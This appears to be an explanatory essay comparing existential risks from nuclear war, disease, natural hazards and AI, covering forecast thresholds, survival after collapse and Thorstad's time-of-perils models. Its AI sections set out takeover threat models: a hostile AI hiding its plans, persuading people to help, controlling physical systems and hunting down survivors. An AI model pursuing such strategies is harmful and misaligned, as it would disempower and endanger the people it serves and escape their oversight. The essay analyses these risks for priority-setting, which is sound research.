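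Some researchers prefer to count only extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh limits the review as far as possible to what could kill everyone, which he calls a simpler question. He also reports an objection from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which depends on what counts as a desirable future. Under Bostrom's 2002 scheme, for example, a society that survived but never developed past a certain point could count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to go beyond human limits. Most people alive today probably don't share that ideal.

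Greaves defends the wider category because some outcomes could be about as bad as extinction, such as an oppressive regime that rules the whole world permanently or a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns. Somebody setting priorities therefore has reason to care about them as well as extinction. Counting only extinction doesn't avoid disputes about value either. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they think helping existing people matters more than bringing new people into existence, but even they would probably want to prevent a permanent tyranny. Some people dislike the word "existential" for outcomes in which humanity still exists. Greaves replies that they could pick another word, or take it to refer to the existence of a flourishing future.

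People also disagree about whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as one, but Carlsmith acknowledges that people can question this. Someone who expects the AIs to create a good future would see much less of a loss. Ord's definition allows for that view, because his "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. The estimate for AI therefore depends partly on how good a future run by AIs would be, an issue that hardly affects estimates for asteroids.

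An estimate can serve readers who disagree about which outcomes to count by listing a separate probability for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment separate when adding up probabilities. If each possible future is counted under only one outcome, the probabilities can be added to give a total, and a reader who thinks one outcome shouldn't count can subtract its probability.

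### What to check in a ranking

The word "catastrophe" covers very different thresholds. Experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study with 272 participants, used "catastrophic" for outcomes that include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population, over 800 times more than a million deaths. Thresholds can differ even within a table. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% for AI beside forecasts of events that kill a tenth of humanity, but according to a note, Carlsmith's figure is for AI systems causing more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which could happen without any deaths. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe by the same date is 5%.

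Different definitions do not explain every gap between estimates. Bridget Williams, with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected estimates for biological risks that range from 0.01% to 3.3%. In the tournament's follow-up survey, seven specialists in biological risk gave a median estimate of about 1% for extinction by 2100. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave 0.17% for a fall of more than 95% in the world population by the same date. Every extinction is also a fall of more than 95%, so the Metaculus figure should be the higher of the two. The difference must come from who was asked or how they were asked.

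The end date can change the order too, even when the outcome stays the same. These are the superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear war:

| By the end of | Global catastrophe, AI | Global catastrophe, nuclear | Extinction, AI | Extinction, nuclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

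The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. They thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050, and five times as likely by 2100. AI's conversion ratio rises from 1% to 4% to 18% over the same dates, so they evidently expected later AI disasters to be deadlier as well as more likely. Rankings for the next five years and for the rest of the century can therefore put different hazards first without contradicting each other.

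It also matters whether an estimate includes outcomes that people survive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers gave the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of them gave more than 10%. These answers don't show how many would have said the same about extinction alone. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thinks this framing itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Whether or not he is right, the survey's AI figure isn't comparable with an extinction-only figure for nuclear war, because it also includes outcomes that people survive.

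## Who survives war, disease and natural disaster, and whether they recover

The low conversion ratios for hazards other than AI reflect an expectation that some people would survive them. Strong evidence supports that expectation for natural disasters, but the evidence on war and disease is thinner. Researchers know even less about whether the survivors would rebuild.

### What the fossil record shows

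Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn the track-record argument behind Ord's natural-risk figures into a formula. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had a one in ten chance of surviving the 200,000 years since the oldest Ethiopian fossils of modern humans, and at 1 in 14,000, about a one in a million chance.

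A longer record gives a tighter limit. The table converts the yearly limits to limits per century. The chance of surviving for the whole record would have been one in ten at the "probably below" rate and one in a million at the "almost certainly below" rate.

| Record | Length | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 years | 0.11% per century | 0.69% per century |
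| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 years | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| All species of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Ord's estimate of 0.01% for natural risk is about the same as the tightest of these limits. That limit depends on the extra assumption that modern humans face roughly the same risk as the genus as a whole did.

The record could be biased. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can date its own fossils, so any species that checks its record will find that it survived, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address this by imagining a very dangerous world, where a human-like species typically lasts 1,000 years and science takes a million years on average to appear. Almost every species there dies out before it has any scientists. The few exceptions develop science unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their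 scientists find a much shorter record than ours. Allowing for this bias raises the one-in-a-million limit by at most a fifth and the one-in-ten limit by about 60%.

The bias would be serious if science always took a long time to appear, say close to 200,000 years. Every species with scientists would then have a long record, and its length would be no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this assumption is too rigid. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million), so this objection works only if early science was even less likely than that. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread across Europe, so the timing evidently varied.

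Humans can only observe a past in which they survived, which can bias risk estimates based on human history. Evidence from other species avoids this problem, because their extinctions had little bearing on whether human scientists would exist, and it gives similar answers. The highest of the usual estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives each species about a 0.02% chance of extinction per century. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

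### Why the record can't limit new technologies

The limits apply only to hazards that have stayed the same or become milder, and modern life may have made some natural hazards worse. Air travel spreads disease, and a government could mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited in *Extinction of the human species*, warns that the record doesn't account for how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The limits still show how large such an effect would have to be. Someone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14.

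Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. By the same formula, if they had carried a 2.8% risk of extinction each year, humanity would still have had a one in ten chance of surviving this long. That yearly risk compounds to 94% over a century. Humanity's survival so far therefore rules out almost nothing about the risk from nuclear war, and nothing at all about the risk from a technology that nobody has built yet.

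Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the highest limit on annual natural risk. The evidence therefore supports placing natural hazards at the bottom of a risk ranking, but the order of the human-made hazards above them depends on judgement and is much less secure.

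### The chance of a nuclear war

An estimate of extinction from nuclear war has to combine the chance of a war, the number of people it would kill and the chance that the survivors die out too. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on the chance of a war. The median probability given for a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 was 5% among 110 specialists and 1% among 41 superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

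The survey counts any incident or series of incidents in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, about 0.12% of the world's population. The 10% threshold in the 2022 tournament is about 80 times as high. The figures below show how much the threshold affects the estimates, with each median also converted to a yearly rate.

| Forecast | Deaths required | Specialists | Superforecasters |
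| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 tournament, by 2050 | 10% of humanity | 3.4% (0.12% a year) | 1.8% (0.06% a year) |
| 2024 survey, before 2045 | 10 million | 5% (0.25% a year) | 1% (0.05% a year) |

The specialists' yearly rate doubles when the threshold drops from a tenth of humanity to 10 million deaths. The superforecasters' rate falls slightly, which would be inconsistent if the same people held both views at the same time, because every war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people. However, the two groups of superforecasters and the questions they answered were different. The 2022 specialist figure comes from only 12 people. Differences this large between panels are a reason not to read much into small gaps between hazards.

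If the yearly risk stays constant, the specialists' 5% becomes 23% over a century and the superforecasters' 1% becomes 5%. If those figures are right, Ord's 0.1% estimate of existential risk from nuclear war implies that between one in 230 and one in 50 of these catastrophes would be existential.

However, the specialists expected the risk to change over time. The median specialist gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. They gave a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO, which they thought would triple the risk. They thought the risk was spread fairly evenly across five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean Peninsula, so easing any one of them would remove only a small part of the total.

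### Nuclear winter and famine

In the nuclear war models with the highest death tolls, most people die of hunger. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail in countries that took no part in the war. *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people (about a quarter of those alive today) could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion (more than 60%) after one between the United States and Russia.

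Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that the two sides mostly agree that the planet would cool a great deal if large amounts of soot rose high enough, but disagree about whether that much soot would rise that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have questioned it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a credible nuclear arsenal has influenced their side of the debate, but he accepts that many of the uncertainties they point to are real.

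The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, does not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on society, and is especially large for the fires and how people would respond. Many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have. Some also assumed that each side would use its whole arsenal, although about half is more likely. The committee's largest scenario for future modelling uses 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

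The dispute affects forecasts of mass death more than forecasts of extinction. By Xia and colleagues' figures, even a war between India and Pakistan would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, though under milder assumptions it might not. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive, and something else would have to kill them for humanity to go extinct.

Ord's estimate for nuclear war is low partly because there is no known way for present arsenals to cause extinction. He adds that nobody has a solid account of how a war could permanently end civilisation. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500, but Ross reports that essentially all nuclear states are now modernising or expanding their arsenals, which weakens Ord's argument.

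The lack of a known route to extinction is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Scientists began modelling nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, nearly 40 years after the first nuclear weapons. Before then, they knew of no way for a war to starve countries that had stayed out of it.

### How few people could survive

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers what would happen after a collapse, which she defines as the failure of almost all the world's industrial food, water, power and government systems for more than six months. She considers three sizes of disaster.

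| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez on extinction within about a generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Luisa Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left. The smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth is about 100 to 1,000 people, and even a smaller group would not necessarily die out. Wiblin and Harris (2021) say in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that 300 survivors might be enough.

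She argues that survivors could live for a year or more on food in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, so many survivors would not need to learn. She expects terrible violence over the remaining food, but thinks it would subside once there were few enough people for the food to go round. Radioactive fallout would kill many people but would not reach everywhere, and cooling would be milder near the equator and in the Southern Hemisphere.

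Rodriguez calculates the chance that every group of survivors would die out. If 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, the chance rises to 45% because there are fewer groups that could survive, though she thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large.

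The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if they are not. For example, if there is a 1% chance of something that would kill all 800 groups, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, about 30 times her figure, and having more groups would not reduce it. Distance between groups protects survivors against droughts, local epidemics and raids, but not against a danger that reaches every group.

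Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent only two or three hours on whether people could farm through a nuclear winter, and relied on interviews as well as published papers. Research on resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight, is more detailed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets from such foods after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, but warns that nobody knows how well industry and trade would work afterwards. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand could feed itself through a nuclear winter, assuming all its trade stops. These studies show that food production may be physically possible. Whether frightened governments would organise it is a harder question, and it affects the number of deaths much more than the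 chance that nobody survives.

### Disease

To cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached. These requirements conflict, because people have less time to spread a disease that kills quickly, and others avoid people with obvious, deadly symptoms. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review found no credible account of how natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 1–5% of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, one of the worst losses in history.

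Isolation protects some people even from a much deadlier disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 survivors, the number in Rodriguez's worst case. For fewer than 1,000 to survive, it would have to spare fewer than one person in eight million, even counting people on remote islands and people who isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it.

Engineered diseases may not have the same limits, because someone trying to cause mass death could release more than one disease or try to delay detection until isolation is too late. The review describes a published "stealth" scenario of this kind, but it ends in the collapse of civilisation rather than extinction.

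Mirror bacteria, a more unusual worry, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. They could infect animals and plants as well as people and spread through the environment, so remote communities might lose their crops even if they never met an infected person.

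Specialists disagree about how much of an existential risk disease poses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged extinction from disease, mainly an engineered one, to be extremely unlikely, while Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is most plausible if one or more diseases combine with other disasters. On that view, the risk from disease depends on the state of the world when the outbreak happens, including whether a war or famine has already weakened it.

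### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez's estimates cover only whether people survive the initial catastrophe. They leave out the chance that survivors never rebuild, or that a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation end in extinction.

The case for recovery is that people have built an industrial civilisation before, starting with less. Unlike early farmers, survivors would have books and metal tools and would know that industry is possible. They would also have seeds, livestock and ruins full of refined metal. The survival record also suggests that small populations without modern technology can last a long time. If rebuilding took 10,000 years, about as long as people farmed before they industrialised, the chance of natural extinction in that time would probably be below 11% based on the 200,000-year record, and below about 1% based on the two-million-year record.

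People who doubt recovery often point to fuel. The first industrial societies ran on coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of it, along with the most accessible oil. Some coal remains near the surface, and survivors could also use wood, water and wind power, but no society has industrialised without fossil fuels. It may still be possible, but the lack of a precedent makes confident estimates of recovery hard to justify.

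Survivors might also lack the knowledge they need to recover. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped men became stranded in the Arctic and died in a place where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. The men lacked the skills that local people had learned over generations. Rodriguez found nearly all the information that would have saved such expeditions in a popular survival handbook. That information helps with hunting and shelter, but making steel or antibiotics takes many specialists who depend on one another, and a scattered population might lose those skills before it needed them again.

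The survivors might also face further disasters. Several past mass extinctions seem to have come from more than one stress at once. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world that huge volcanic eruptions were already damaging. Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to the worst outcomes of climate change, partly because warming could make other disasters worse. A nuclear war would likewise leave governments less able to deal with a pandemic.

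These arguments strongly affect the ranking. Using the superforecasters' figures for 2100, nuclear war would be as large an existential risk as AI extinction if about one in ten wars that killed a tenth of humanity led to extinction or permanent collapse (0.38% ÷ 4%). If the AI estimate also includes takeovers that people survive, that share would have to be nearly four in ten. The evidence on survival makes extinction after a war look unlikely, but it is much less informative about permanent collapse.

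### Surviving a hostile AI

The case for ranking AI above war and disease is that the same protections might not work against it. After a nuclear war, the climate would recover within about a decade. A hostile AI system that kept running could search for people in hiding and deliberately stop survivors from growing food or repairing power stations indefinitely, which neither soot nor a virus can do. Rodriguez's calculation would also not hold for such a system, because it could reach every group of survivors.

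One objection is that an AI would have to reach the same scattered people as any other hazard. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

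RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone, produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs or contaminate all the usable farmland. According to the report, a combination of engineered diseases could plausibly kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI managed to have enough of them made in secret.

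Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had extinction as its goal, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding its plans, and could keep operating without humans. Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard to achieve and could not happen by accident, but he finds it plausible that somebody could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

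The four things required for extinction may tend to come together, which would make extinction more likely than if they were independent. If each had a 30% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.8% if they were independent, and 30% if a system capable of one were always capable of the others. These figures are only illustrations, and the true relationship is probably somewhere in between. An AI that could run power plants and factories without people, for example, would already control many of the physical systems it needed.

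An AI may not need to aim for extinction either, if people die as a side effect of industrial expansion after it takes over. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction could not happen by accident, but they considered how an AI could kill everyone deliberately, so their conclusion applies less clearly to deaths from industrial expansion.

Critics of the RAND study add that a conqueror rarely has to kill everyone, or even most people, to take control. The Netherlands had about nine million people in 1940 and surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them. If an AI gained control without killing most people, through force, persuasion or control of money and communications, it could then deal with those who remained over decades or centuries. Isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle to it than they are to a disease, which has to reach them before it dies out.

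The reply is persuasive about what could follow a takeover, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. RAND's four requirements, especially the ability to operate without humans, are still useful for judging that. An AI that killed most people while it still needed them to run power stations, make chips and repair machines would destroy its own means of survival. Until machines can do that work, an AI disaster would probably leave survivors, much as a war or pandemic would. This fits the steep rise in the superforecasters' conversion ratio for AI between 2030 and 2100.

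## AI as a single transition or a yearly hazard

AI ranks first partly because forecasters expect an AI disaster to leave few survivors, and partly because of when they expect the danger to come. They usually treat nuclear war as a constant hazard, so its risk builds up slowly and never ends. They usually treat AI as a transition risk. At some point people build transformative AI, meaning machines that can do almost any work better than humans, and humanity either keeps control of its future or loses it. The risk for a given period is then a product:

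P(AI catastrophe) = P(transformative AI arrives in the period) × P(the transition fails, if it arrives)

### How Ord reached one in ten

Ord gets his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying two probabilities. He gives an even chance that AI agents able to do almost any task better than people will arrive within a century, and a one in five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The even chance is his reading of what experts believe, according to a passage of *The precipice* quoted in the forum thread *Why is Toby Ord’s likelihood of human extinction due to AI*.

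Splitting the figure into two factors makes it easier to locate a disagreement. Ord imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100, and thinks this isn't far from his own view because a little evidence could move someone from one number to the other. If the sceptic agrees with him about arrival, they disagree only about the second factor, which the sceptic would put at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 5.

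The first factor, the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2120, now looks too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published arrival dates from 2027 to 2047. The 2047 date comes from a survey of AI researchers, and the median on Metaculus in April 2026 was 2032. Ord expects a longer wait than many people do, but he told Wiblin in 2026 only that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, which leaves most of his century for it to arrive. If the chance of arrival by 2120 is 90% and the chance of failure stays at one in five, the AI risk is 18%, and AI's share of the sum of Ord's risk estimates rises from 53% to 67%.

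The two factors may not be independent, though, because early arrival leaves less time to prepare, which could make failure more likely. Someone who shortens their forecast without changing the second factor is assuming that the lost time doesn't affect the chance of failure.

### Comparing a burst with a steady risk

Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI, which makes AI 100 times as dangerous over the century. If the nuclear risk stayed at 0.1% a century, it would take about 105 centuries to add up to 10% (0.999^105 ≈ 0.9). The 10% from AI might fall within a couple of decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about 0.5% a year, against 0.001% a year for nuclear war, so AI would be about 500 times as dangerous during those years.

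The period a budget covers therefore greatly affects the comparison. The table assumes that the transition starts ten years from now and lasts 20 years, and it uses Ord's totals for both hazards.

| Period from now | AI | Nuclear war | AI ÷ nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 0% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 20 years | 5.1% | 0.02% | about 260 |
| 30 years | 10% | 0.03% | about 330 |
| 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
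| 1,000 years | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 10,500 years | 10% | 10% | 1 |

Moving the start of the transition changes the early rows a lot and the later ones very little. If two people agree on how dangerous AI is, but one expects the transition in 15 years and the other in five, the first could rank AI last among risks over the next ten years and the second could rank it first.

The nuclear risk isn't constant, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that war has become a more realistic possibility since 2019. But even if the nuclear risk tripled permanently, the AI risk would still be 33 times as large over the century, so the assumption of a constant nuclear risk matters much less than the date of the AI transition.

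### The time of perils

A risk estimate for one century does not cover what happens afterwards. Many people who think the present risk is high also think it will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity gets through the next century or the next few. This idea is called the "time of perils", a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many worlds invent dangerous technology and either learn to limit it or die out.

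The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on this idea. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model by Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is the value of each coming century multiplied by the chance of surviving it and all those before it:

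V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, say a tenth, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, which is this century plus the expected future after it. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger cut protects a shorter expected future, and neither is worth more than one century of human life.

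In this model, a higher risk does not make safety work more valuable, as most people would expect, and in some versions it makes it less valuable. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%. If the value of each century also grows linearly, a 10% cut in the risk is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% a century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, remarks that people on both sides may have been arguing for their opponents, because a higher estimate of the risk weakens the case for reducing it.

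The time of perils reverses this result, on two conditions. Thorstad lets the high risk r last for N centuries and then drop to a lower level for good. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term can never exceed v, so a large gain has to come from the second. That requires the dangerous period to be short, since (1 − r)^(N−1) shrinks quickly as N grows, and the later risk to be very low, since otherwise V_safe is small. These are the values of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries, if the risk during the perils is 20% a century. The columns for two, five and 20 centuries are Thorstad's, and the same formula gives the column for one.

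| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 3 |

Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century period followed by a 0.1% risk, but his formula and his own table give 16.

He compares the two situations to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on safety. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

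### What has to be true for AI to deserve priority

The same reasoning can test whether a high figure for AI justifies giving it priority. The table below shows the value of cutting the AI risk from 10% to 9% under four assumptions about later centuries. It uses Ord's estimates for this century, 10% for AI and 8.7% for all other risks combined, and keeps Thorstad's assumption that every century is worth the same.

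| After this century | Total risk per century | Value of the cut, in centuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the risks recur, including AI | 17.8% | 0.05 |
| AI risk ends, the others continue | 8.7% | 0.1 |
| All risks fall to a low level | 0.1% | 9 |
| All risks fall to a very low level | 0.01% | 91 |

The end of the AI transition greatly raises the value of reducing AI risk only if the other risks fall as well. If AI becomes safe but engineered pandemics and unknown technologies remain as dangerous as Ord thinks they are now, humanity can expect about ten more centuries after this one, and the value of reducing the AI risk only doubles.

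A small risk that never ends can also matter more than its place in a ranking suggests. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk in this century only, that nuclear war carries 0.1% in every century, and that there are no other hazards. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth adds about 10 centuries to humanity's expected future. Cutting the nuclear risk by a tenth for this century alone adds 0.09 centuries. Cutting it by a tenth permanently adds about 100, roughly as much as removing the AI risk altogether. However, hardly anything people do now is likely to be permanent, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk in the very distant future. The cut in nuclear risk would have to last for more than 100 centuries to match cutting the AI risk by a tenth.

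### Whether the risk will fall

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examines three reasons to think the danger will pass and finds none strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord describes virtues that a whole civilisation could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk so much. He takes unity as an example. If the whole world acted together, a country with 5% of the world's people would have 20 times as many people to protect, while India and China, with more than 15% each, would have less than seven times as many. Even if countries cared 20 times as much about existential risk, the risk would fall by far less than the argument requires.

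The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument. In his model, existential risk rises with the goods people consume and falls with the output of a safety sector:

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is consumption, H is safety output, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, one more purchase matters less and staying alive matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers into safety. The risk rises, then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he points out that most people who fear AI or engineered disease blame new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send them towards it. Each country would also rather leave the cost of safety to others, so the world may not allocate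 its resources well.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad thinks a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI that had taken control of Earth.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, which matters most for ranking AI. Advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single body that could manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. If the argument is right, the AI transition would determine how large the other risks are for the rest of history, as well as whether AI destroys humanity. AI safety work would then be more valuable than AI's share of total risk suggests. But a body that powerful could also become the unrecoverable dystopia that Ord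 counts as an existential catastrophe, so the argument depends on humanity both surviving the transition and avoiding such a dystopia.

Critics say that Thorstad's conclusion requires much more certainty than he can have. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that it follows only if there is almost no chance of ever reducing existential risk to almost nothing. A calculation with Thorstad's own numbers supports this. Suppose someone gives a one in ten chance that the perils last two centuries and then risk falls to 0.01% a century, and otherwise expects 20% a century forever. The expected value of a 10% cut in this century's risk is 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16 centuries. Almost all of that value comes from the case the person thinks unlikely.

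Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low chance that humans survive for a billion years. An even chance of lasting that long requires an average risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. That is some 1,400 times lower than Ord's figure for natural risk alone, so people would have to control natural hazards too. Still, a 1% chance of achieving this would make the expected future very long, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule out a chance that large.

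Thorstad disputes only the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and he accepts that some safety work may be worth its cost for people alive today. His model is compatible with ranking AI first in a budget for this century. Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. They find that even a small probability justifies heavy spending on safety, and that the planner might choose not to build transformative AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. The result changes only if greater wealth can keep raising well-being without limit, because a small chance of enormous riches can then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk.

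### If the danger comes back with every new system

Ord has described existential risk as rising from century to century, whereas treating AI as a single transition assumes one moment of danger. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), he put the risk at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first, and expected the twenty-second to be "even more dangerous". He saw no natural end to the rise until people discover almost every possible technology, go extinct or decide to change course. If he knew that they would not change course this century, he would put this century's risk at 1 in 2 or 1 in 3. At 1 in 3 per century, humanity would have about a 30% chance of surviving three centuries.

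AI could follow this pattern if each generation of systems carries its own risk of catastrophe. If a developer replaced its most powerful system every two years, the risk from each system would have to stay at about 0.2% to keep the total for a century at Ord's 10%. A 1% risk from each system would bring the total to 39%.

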